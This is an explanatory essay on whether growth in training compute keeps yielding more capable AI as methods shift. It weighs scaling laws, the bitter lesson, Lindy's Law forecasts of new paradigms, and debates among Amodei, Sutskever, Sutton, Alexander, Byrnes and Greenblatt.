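# Does more compute keep producing more capable AI as training methods change?

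## Compute, capability and the three claims called scaling

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer changes these numbers little by little until the network does well at some task. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers call *compute*. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. It attributes most of that growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. For the leading language models, which read and write text, it estimates roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020.

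The systems became far more capable over the same years, and many people in the field think growth in compute is the main reason. Before the 2020s, most researchers looked for better network designs instead, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Prominent figures in the industry attribute this change to the discovery of *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that predict how one training method's results change as compute, data or model size grows.

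But those formulas described one way of using compute, and developers have since moved much of their compute to other uses. Whether more compute keeps producing more capable AI when its uses change is a separate question from whether a particular formula holds. People use the word "scaling" for both claims, and also for a forecast about the future.

### How to count compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4 model, took about 5e26 FLOP.

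A short derivation gives the usual rule for language models. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network multiplies some value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. This forward pass ends in a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

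training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2e24 FLOP. If the developer goes through the text twice, the tokens count twice. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to filling its database, counts only the active parameters. When a trained model answers a question, it runs only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

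When developers keep these quantities secret, researchers can estimate compute from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI reported that training its 2020 model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, so assuming training used 30 percent of that peak, the total comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. Because such assumptions can be wrong, Epoch AI grades its estimates by precision: the best should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the middling ones within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones, which include its figure for GPT-4, within a factor of about 31. A factor of 31 is about one and a half tenfold steps in either direction, a wide margin when the dispute is over how much capability one tenfold step adds. Epoch AI also infers compute from test scores for some developers that don't disclose it, and warns that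 anyone studying how scores depend on compute must exclude those entries to avoid circular reasoning.

### Where the compute goes

A *training method* is any way of turning compute and data into a capable model. In *pretraining*, the method to which the six-FLOP rule applies, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training procedure adjusts it according to its scores. Besides training, compute also goes to inference and research experiments. *Inference compute* is what a finished model uses to answer, including any reasoning it writes out first. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* distinguishes it from RL compute because developers use RL compute during training, whereas inference requires more compute every time somebody uses the model. Research experiments,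 the trial runs in which a laboratory finds out what works, also take a large share of compute.

The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) has grown a lot. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated, in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, that pretraining took more than 99.9 percent of a model's training compute. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that laboratories were using more compute for RL than for pretraining. He was relying on what people said on Twitter, so his remark is weak evidence for the exact proportion. But his explanation is sound enough: RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write very long attempts and learns relatively little from each.

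Outsiders most easily overlook the compute used for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on the final runs behind released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. These are shares of money. The final runs' share of the FLOP performed is probably higher, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Anthropic's stock-market filing covers its whole compute budget, which came to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and training, research and the company's internal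 use of its Claude models took about two thirds or more. Anthropic does not disclose how much went to each of those three uses.

"More compute" can mean a bigger final training run, more compute for research experiments, or longer reasoning for each answer. A formula fitted to pretraining covers only the size of a run. A claim about progress across the whole field also has to account for the experiments, because developers use them to find new training methods.

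### What to measure capability by

Capability has no natural unit like the FLOP, so the claim that it rises with compute is indefinite until a measure is chosen. The choice of measure also affects what a steady rise looks like. For example, a system that goes from 90 to 95 percent correct on a test has gained five percentage points and halved its errors.

Researchers measure capability in four main ways. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a pretrained model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of problems, such as mathematics or programming problems, that a model gets right. Combined indices merge many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The fourth measure is the length of task a model can complete,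 which the evaluation organisation METR expresses as the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate.

### Three claims under one word

People in the industry have applied the word "scaling" to parameters, compute, data and its quality, and lately to RL and the length of written reasoning. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay from a practitioner's point of view, points out that clear laws exist only for the much narrower relationship between model size, the amount of text from a fixed source, and the loss on further text from that source. The essay does not dispute that scaling works more broadly, but it criticizes people for treating the broad idea as if it were as well established as the narrow result.

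The narrow claim is that a **scaling law** holds for one training method. If researchers keep the method the same and vary the compute, the results follow a curve that they can fit to small runs and extend to larger ones. For pretraining, the curve typically has the form L ≈ E + K × C^(−κ), where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor the loss cannot go below, K is a constant, and κ sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

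The **compute-to-capability relation** is the claimed rise in the best capability attainable as compute grows, whichever training method is used. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a way to estimate it. For each amount of pretraining compute, they find the benchmark score that only the top 2 percent of finished models exceed, and they call the resulting curve a capability boundary. They avoid the single highest score because freak results are common. The boundary depends on what developers know how to do at the time, and the paper notes that a new kind of recipe could raise it at the same compute. The curves count only pretraining compute, so if a developer adds a great deal of RL afterwards, the effect of that extra compute appears as a better method.

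The **compute bet** is the forecast that capability will keep rising with compute because new training methods will take over when old ones yield smaller gains. Someone can make this bet without knowing what the next method will be, but the bet depends on one arriving in time.

A scaling law can hold even when more compute stops producing more capability. The formula above describes diminishing returns, and it can stay accurate until the loss can barely fall any further. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls it a ratio law because it fixes how loss changes relative to compute, not what level of capability a given budget will produce. The loss may also keep falling while the abilities people care about hardly improve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that a model trained on ordinary web text picks up forum styles and celebrity gossip long before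 it learns any serious mathematics, because mathematics is so rare in that text. Better prediction of web text should still help a little with new mathematical problems, according to the essay, but the rate of improvement becomes extremely low. The essay presents this as a practitioner's tacit knowledge and reports no experiment. If it is right, and if no other method does better, a forecaster could predict the loss accurately and still badly overestimate the next model's abilities.

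The relation can also hold while the bet fails. Even if the best attainable capability has risen with compute through every change of method so far, that record covers only methods people have already found. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord grants that the long-term trend may turn out like Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He describes Moore's law as a series of stacked S-curves, in which each technique improves and then levels off, and the next starts improving in time to continue the trend. But nobody knows whether new methods will always arrive in time, and he thinks this uncertainty should lower anyone's confidence in the trend.

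The failure of one method to keep scaling does not refute the relation either. Sutskever's interview shows how easily readers can confuse the claims. He said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, which readers could take to mean that adding compute had stopped working. He later clarified that scaling up current methods would continue to bring improvements, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). In the interview he had also wondered whether the word still fits if a laboratory finds a wholly different way to train models, asking "is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" Defenders of the compute bet can accept either description, provided the resources yield more when used in the new way than they did before.

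### An illustration with two methods

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two training methods, A and B, face a test with a maximum score of 100.

| Training compute | Method A | Method B | Best score if both methods are known | Best score if B is never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 40 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 43 | 50 | 50 | 43 |

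Over two successive tenfold increases in compute, A gains 10 points and then 3, while B gains 18 and then 12. Neither improves at a steady rate, but the best attainable score rises by exactly 10 points at each step because developers switch from A to B somewhere between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP.

Suppose two forecasters have seen only A's first two results. One extends the line of best scores and predicts 50 at 1e26 FLOP. The other has studied A closely, knows it is about to flatten, and predicts 43. If somebody finds B, the first forecaster is right about the field without knowing how it would happen, while the second is right about A but wrong about the field. If nobody finds B, the last tenfold increase in compute adds 3 points and the second forecaster is right about both. Neither could have known from A's curve whether somebody would find B.

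B would also have been easy to miss, because it trails by 10 points at 1e24 FLOP, and a laboratory that tested it only at that size would have had good reason to drop it. The usual measure for such comparisons is the *efficiency gain*, the factor by which a better method or better data cuts the compute needed for a given result. If we draw straight lines between the points (with compute in powers of ten), B reaches a score of 43 at about 2.6e25 FLOP, while A needs 1e26, so the gain is nearly four. For a score of 40, B needs about one and a half times as much compute as A, so switching to B would waste compute. B is a *scale-dependent improvement*, one whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute used. This makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and ideas. Of the 10 points gained in the last step, staying with A would have gained 3. The other 7 required both the discovery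 of B and enough compute to make B worth using.

### Laws, growth and value

Ord divides the subject differently, into the scaling laws, the yearly growth in the compute that developers put into their leading pretraining runs, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. A change in any one of these can slow progress even if the other two stay the same.

The scaling law relates loss to compute, so the speed of improvement also depends on how fast compute grows. In his thread with Tremlett, Ord gives the slope of the pretraining curves as about −0.05, which means that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to that power. Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a millionfold increase. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the law does hold over many orders of magnitude, but that the rate of return it describes is rather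 bad. If compute grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years, and loss falls by about 8 percent each year. If tighter budgets meant that compute only doubled each year, the yearly improvement would drop to about 3 percent, even though the results would still fit the same curve exactly.

No formula for loss can predict how much a company's customers will value the somewhat better text predictor that a tenfold increase in compute produces. OpenAI published a pair of graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and suggested that compute drives revenue. Ord doubted this, because revenue would have to rise in direct proportion to compute (an exponent of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 in the law for loss) and keep doing so through the shift from pretraining to RL and inference. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines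 how much compute the company can afford.

Ord's own forecast depends on these distinctions. He is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will continue to hold, but he expects the gains from RL and inference to dwindle as pretraining's have, because steady improvement requires exponentially more input. Unless new methods make up for this, he expects added compute to matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020.

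## Why the relation might outlast any one training method, and why it might not

Ord's forecast allows one exception, since new methods may make up for the shrinking gains from old ones. Many proponents of scaling compute think this normally happens, and at least one thought so before language models dominated the field. Their argument draws on theory and the history of AI, so its strength depends on its premises.

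### A short list of things that matter

In 2017 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but then worked at OpenAI, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Language models were then only one line of work among many. Amodei's colleague Alec Radford was building GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, while other researchers worked on robotics, treated reasoning as a separate problem, or used RL to train systems that played Go, Dota and StarCraft.

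In February 2026, Amodei described the document to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little and a few basic things matter a lot, of which he recalled seven. The first four are the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) that keeps working no matter how much compute a developer uses. The sixth and seventh concern normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that a large training run doesn't go wrong.

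The fifth item extends the hypothesis beyond language models. In Amodei's view, predicting text is one objective that scales, and pursuing a goal through RL is another. If he is right about both, developers can move compute from pretraining to RL and keep getting more capable systems. He told Patel that Anthropic now sees the same scaling in RL as in pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks, and that other companies have published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises by about the same amount each time they double the training. He gave no figures of his own, although Patel had just remarked that no scaling law for RL was publicly known.

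The document's early date makes it somewhat more credible. Amodei wrote it when language models might still have lost to another line of work, which was harder than fitting a theory to them after they had succeeded. By his account, the hypothesis has since held through a change of method, though he gave it only about even odds when he first saw scaling results in 2019. However, its list of factors is so broad that it hardly singles out compute. The list includes better data and better objectives, which are what researchers usually mean by a new method, and the hypothesis does not predict when somebody will find the next one.

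The relation also depends on how far gains spread beyond the tasks used in training. Amodei recalled that GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction, and that getting better at fiction did not help much with other kinds of text. General ability appeared only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. He thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from contest mathematics to programming to many other tasks, and that general ability will follow again. Patel objected that a system with the core of human learning ability would not need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or web browsing. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens while people learn from far fewer words, but he guessed that this doesn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already given the human brain much of its structure, so training also has to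 do some of what evolution did for people. That may explain why training takes so much data, but it doesn't show that ability will spread from the tasks used in RL to other tasks. If it doesn't spread, more compute will add separate skills rather than general ability.

### Seventy years of precedent

Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as the one Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published two years later. Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) starts from the price of compute, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if the amount of compute were fixed, in which case the way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first. But in slightly more time than a research project takes, far more compute becomes available, and the built-in knowledge then gets in the way of methods that could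 use the extra compute. Sutton writes that search, in which the machine tries many possibilities, and learning are two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

He supports this with four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

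Speech recognition is the most useful of these cases here because more compute kept improving results through two changes of method. Together, the cases support the claim that methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods that can't. They don't establish a rate of progress, or show that a suitable method will be ready when the compute is. In speech recognition, Sutton writes, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Cheaper compute doesn't guarantee that such a means will be found. Someone who predicted in 1997 that programs using search would soon beat the best Go players, as one had in chess, would have been right about the outcome but two decades early, and Sutton says that learning by self-play was also important to the success in Go.

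His mechanism also accounts for only part of the recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of that growth came from higher spending. Hardware has become cheaper for many reasons unrelated to AI, but spending can keep growing only as long as someone is willing to pay more.

Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that they clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn by imitating what people wrote. He expects them to lose out to systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, and can therefore get more data than the internet holds. He said this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

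Patel suggested that developers could begin with a language model and put later compute into learning from experience. Sutton replied that in every earlier case people could also have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers become locked into the approach they know. He also thinks a language model has no real goal and so cannot tell a right action from a wrong one. When Patel mentioned a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is more like computation, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it.

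So Sutton and Amodei accept the same lesson but disagree about the method that now receives most of the industry's money. We can't use the lesson to tell in advance which method will win. Both men expect more compute to keep producing more capable systems, so their disagreement is less damaging to the bet on compute than it looks. But if Sutton is right that developers need to start over, the best available systems might stop improving until the new ones catch up.

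### What happens when a method stalls

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that any such pause would be short. In May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he addressed people who feel reassured because they believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, will require a new method. Among the sceptics of language models he mentions are Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. His argument goes roughly like this:

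1. In the past, new methods kept scaling going after an old one had passed the point where it turned compute into results efficiently.
2. Language models still turn compute into results, so the leading laboratories won't risk a change yet. If progress stops, they will try out the proposals they already have.
3. Most of the five years between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT went into scaling up. The laboratories have now done this, so they can give a new method full-sized compute at once.
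4. Therefore a stall would cost a few months of confusion, and progress would then resume from the same level at the same rate.

The point about the existing stock of compute is the strongest part of this argument. In the earlier example of methods A and B, a laboratory might have dropped B because it looked worse in small tests. A laboratory with plenty of compute can test methods at the scale where their advantages begin to show.

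The historical premise is weaker. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning at length before answering, which he dates to 2024, and Amodei says pretraining is still giving gains. That change of method shows that laboratories will adopt something new without a crisis. This is encouraging for the compute bet, but it doesn't show how fast they would recover from a crisis.

Alexander has also described a case in which no new technology replaced the last one. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, he traces the airspeed record through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one took over. The last, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop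 anything faster. Demand for better AI is much stronger at present, but sustaining the trend means paying for several times as much compute every year.

The claim that progress would resume at the same rate depends on this growth. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now, so scaling that recently took six years would take 20 to 25. If compute now grows fivefold a year, it would then grow only about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year. A successor that arrived in 2027 could improve at the old pace, but one that arrived in 2032 could improve far more slowly than language models did, even if it started with all the compute that the laboratories had built.

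### Whether ideas or compute are in short supply

Alexander assumes that the labs have a supply of promising ideas, but Sutskever doubts it. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that there are now more companies than ideas because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried one thing after another, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a year or two.

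Sutskever describes pretraining as one particular recipe. Developers mixed compute and data into a network and could count on a better result from a bigger mixture. Companies loved this because it was a less risky investment than research, whose results nobody can promise. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever does not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, though he is sure it would make a difference. If scale grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes slightly less than three years, so developers might train such systems around the end of 2028. He offered no measurement to support his view, but he argues that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He notes that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain our good eyesight, he says, but it can't have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which people also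 learn quickly from little practice. He concludes that people have a better way of learning than AI does. He thinks current methods will improve for a while and then "peter out", and he expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

If that is right, the next step needs an idea more than compute. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's. Patel answered that the transformer did not become standard immediately, and that people adopted it as they confirmed its value with more and more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company would tell the next transformer from a fragile idea without the resources of its larger rivals. Sutskever replied that rivals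 divide their compute among many projects, and that his company has enough to prove its ideas.

Both of them may be right, but about different stages of the work. Finding the transformer took little compute, while finding out how good it was took a lot. So the stock of compute can shorten the time between a discovery and its full use, as Alexander argues, without making the discovery itself happen much sooner. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Sutskever runs a company with less compute than its main rivals and Amodei runs one that spends billions of dollars on it.

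One of Sutskever's examples also shows that the choice between "research" and "scaling" may matter little in practice. A value function estimates partway through a task whether things are going well, so a model in RL training can learn from a long attempt before finishing it. Sutskever thinks that developers could get the same results without one, only more slowly. A value function would therefore make training more efficient, and a laboratory that adopted one would have good reason to buy more compute.

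### How long a successor might take

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose that a method has gone *a* years without a successor of equal importance and will have gone *T* years when one finally appears. Nobody knows *T*. But if today is an ordinary moment in that period, the fraction *a/T* is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. A successor appears within *t* years if *T* is no more than *a + t*, which happens when *a/T* is at least *a/(a + t)*. This gives:

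chance of a successor within t years = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(t + a)

The chance is 50 percent when *t* equals *a*, and 25 percent when *t* equals *a*/3. Alexander dates transformer language models to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so in 2026 they are 9 and 16 years old.

| Advance as important as | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
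| Transformer language models | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander reports the 25 and 50 percent figures and concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as important as the transformer should give AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years. That follows from the formula, and it is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that a new method must be decades away. The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next such advance will take more than 27 years. He thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will soon contribute to the research.

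The formula is known as Gott's rule, after J. Richard Gott, who published it in 1993, and its derivation has a well-known flaw. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves showed that the step about an ordinary moment works only for someone who doesn't know the present age. If something is known to be *a* years old, its chance of lasting another *t* years is the share of such things that last at least *a + t* years, divided by the share that last at least *a* years. This matches Gott's rule only if the share that survives is inversely proportional to time, so that half as many things last 20 years as last 10, and half as many last 200 as last 100. Caves concluded that people should use the rule only where they can't identify any natural time scale.

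He gives an example from baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that they had the same chance each year as every other team gives 26 percent. They won in 2005. A forecaster can also identify time scales in AI, such as the growth of compute and the supply of text. Alexander's own remark about the number of researchers is a reason to replace the rule with a better model.

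Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, found a sounder basis for it by showing that the effect arises even when the yearly chance of an ending is constant or rises over time, provided that nobody knows how large that chance is. Each year without a successor is then evidence that successors are rare. In the simplest version, the yearly rate *r* is constant and all values of *r* are treated as equally likely at the start. The chance of no successor for *x* years is e^(−rx), and adding this up over all values of *r* gives 1/*x*. After *a* years without a successor, the chance of going another *t* years without one is therefore 1/(*a + t*) divided by 1/*a*, or *a/(a + t)*, as in Alexander's calculation.

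This makes the rule a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows almost nothing else, but the precise figures are less secure. The blog post *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* gives the general form of the distribution behind Lindy's Law, in which something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of lasting at least another *t* years equal to *a/(a + t)* raised to a power *c*. Alexander's figures assume that *c* is 1. If it were 2, a nine-year-old method would have a 25 percent chance of a successor within 1.4 years, and if it were one half, within 7 years. Alexander says in his essay on sigmoids that he doesn't know what this kind of distribution means for AI.

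The result also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list includes neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and reasoning at length (2024). The last four gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They may have shrunk because progress has sped up, or because people remember smaller advances when they are recent. The rule gives a 50 percent chance of an advance as important as the one in 2024 within two years, and the same chance of one as important as deep learning within 16 years.

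This calculation also conflicts with Alexander's expectation of a few months of confusion. Suppose that language models stall in 2030 and nobody has found an equally important successor. Language models will then be 13 years old, and Lindy's Law gives about a 4 percent chance that a successor turns up within the next six months. By this rule, the longer the field has gone without a successor, the longer it should expect to wait. To expect a recovery within months, one has to believe that a good successor already exists and only needs a proper trial, or that a much smaller advance would be enough. Either could be true, but Lindy's Law gives no reason to think so.

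### If a new method needs far less compute

Alexander also assumes that a successor would start at the scale where language models left off. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects otherwise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He argues that the brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, and that the same design, unmodified, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no direct use on the African savannah. He guesses that a system with such an algorithm could reach human level after training from scratch on one consumer graphics card, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4. A thousandth of that is about 2e22 FLOP, or 25,000 times less than Grok 4's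 training run.

On this view, today's curves relating compute to performance will be irrelevant once the new method arrives. Byrnes notes that even transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, follow different curves in the 2020 study of scaling laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier raised a similar objection to Bio Anchors, a forecast based on estimates of how much compute human-level AI would need.

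Byrnes could be right and the relation between compute and capability could still hold, because the new method might also do better with more compute. But the compute bet would be of little use, because capability would leap at a fixed amount of compute, possibly in a small laboratory that no forecaster was watching. Byrnes thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive system of this kind to one far better than people at nearly everything.

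He doesn't defend the figure of one graphics card in this essay, and he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, citing the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

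The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, so its early gains would blend into the existing trend, although a big enough change could make that trend steeper. He also expects the method to work first at enormous scale. More than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a single graphics card, someone with a far larger cluster would have trained a system that could automate much of AI research. He doesn't think a method with a simple core would necessarily develop quickly. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to reach their present level.

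Greenblatt used DeepMind's Go-playing systems to estimate roughly how much compute AI needs to move through the human range. He estimated that each tenfold increase in compute raised their play by two to four standard deviations of human ability, so going from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. If that rate held over the same range of about 5.5 standard deviations, the gain would require between four and five tenfold increases. A method like this would follow a new curve, but compute would still matter a great deal.

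Byrnes answered that he was counting only from the point where the new method can do impressive things that language models can't, and that most of the work would be over by then. He also doubts that adding imitation of human text would help the new method. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaZero, which surpassed those programs by learning from its own play, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy, language models would already be doing a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, and that overtaking them would require vast computing resources.

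So Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether half-finished versions of the new method would be useful. Evolution somewhat supports Greenblatt's view, because it works in small steps and tends to keep changes that help on their own, which suggests that the brain's algorithm has useful parts. But those parts may not be good enough to compete with a language model, which is the standard Byrnes has in mind. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how suddenly people will work out how to build it.

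### The methods nobody remembers

Sutton's cases and Alexander's list contain only methods that succeeded. A reader of *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* made the same complaint about Lindy's Law, saying that people notice the old programming languages that are still around, such as Lisp and Fortran, and forget contemporaries such as APL and PL/I. Someone who studies only the AI methods that turned more compute into more capability will overestimate the chance that the next method does too. Estimating that chance properly would require listing every method that researchers had tried with much more compute and counting the disappointments, which neither Sutton nor Alexander attempts.

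Defenders of the compute bet can partly answer this by pointing out that only one method has to succeed. If researchers try 100 independent ideas and each has a 3 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95 percent. The record of the best attainable capability depends only on the methods that worked, so forgotten failures don't distort it.

It is hard to say when the next successful method will come, and the ideas being tried may not be independent. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well without clearly surpassing it. This may mean that the choice of design matters little and compute matters a lot, as Amodei would expect. But it may also mean that all these designs share a limit, in which case a hundred variations on them could all fail for the same reason.

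### What would count against the claim

If language models keep improving, people will credit the bitter lesson, and if systems that learn from experience replace them, Sutton will count that as another instance of it. Amodei says he has seen very little that is inconsistent with his hypothesis. A claim that fits every new method risks predicting nothing. To test it, forecasters have to say in advance how they will measure capability, which compute they will count, and how long progress can pause before they concede that no new method arrived in time.

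The clearest sign of failure would be a long plateau in capability. At the recent rate of growth, leading developers would take about three years to increase their total compute a hundredfold, including what they use for RL and experiments. If the best scores on broad tests barely moved over that increase, despite plenty of room for improvement, that would be strong evidence against the compute bet. If another decade of compute growth also brought no improvement, it would be hard to keep believing in the compute-to-capability relation at all. An end to the gains from pretraining alone would not be evidence against either the bet or the relation.

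The relation could also fail less visibly, if RL kept raising scores on the kinds of task that developers train on without improving performance on unfamiliar work. Many published scores would still rise with compute, but Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 would be wrong.

A small laboratory overtaking the leaders with a thousandth of their compute, which Byrnes thinks is possible, would also count against the bet. Forecasts based on compute would have failed, even if the new method went on to improve with scale.

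Some forecasters expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade, which would be a further test. If compute is the main source of progress, capability should then improve more slowly too, unless better methods arrive faster than before. If capability kept improving at the old pace while compute grew a third or a quarter as fast, and AI systems had not meanwhile taken over much of the research, then compute was probably never as important as the people betting on it believed.

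## What controlled pretraining experiments establish

The effects of additional compute have been measured best in pretraining. Researchers train many small models in nearly the same way, varying only the number of parameters, the amount of text, or both. They then fit a scaling law to the results and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. Ideally, someone then trains the larger model to test the prediction.

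At each point in a text, a model in these experiments assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among about seven equally likely tokens (e^1.94 ≈ 7).

### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power of the parameters, the tokens or the compute, provided that nothing else was holding the model back:

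loss = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ tokens)^0.095

loss = (2.7 × 10^28 ÷ compute in FLOP)^0.050

Under the last formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent, whatever the starting point. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and some of the lines held over more than seven tenfold steps.

Much of what network designers used to work on made little difference. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. Amodei, who advised the project, had expected something like this in 2017. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell along with loss on the web pages, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. This is some evidence that gains on one kind of text extend to others, though it doesn't show that they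 extend beyond text.

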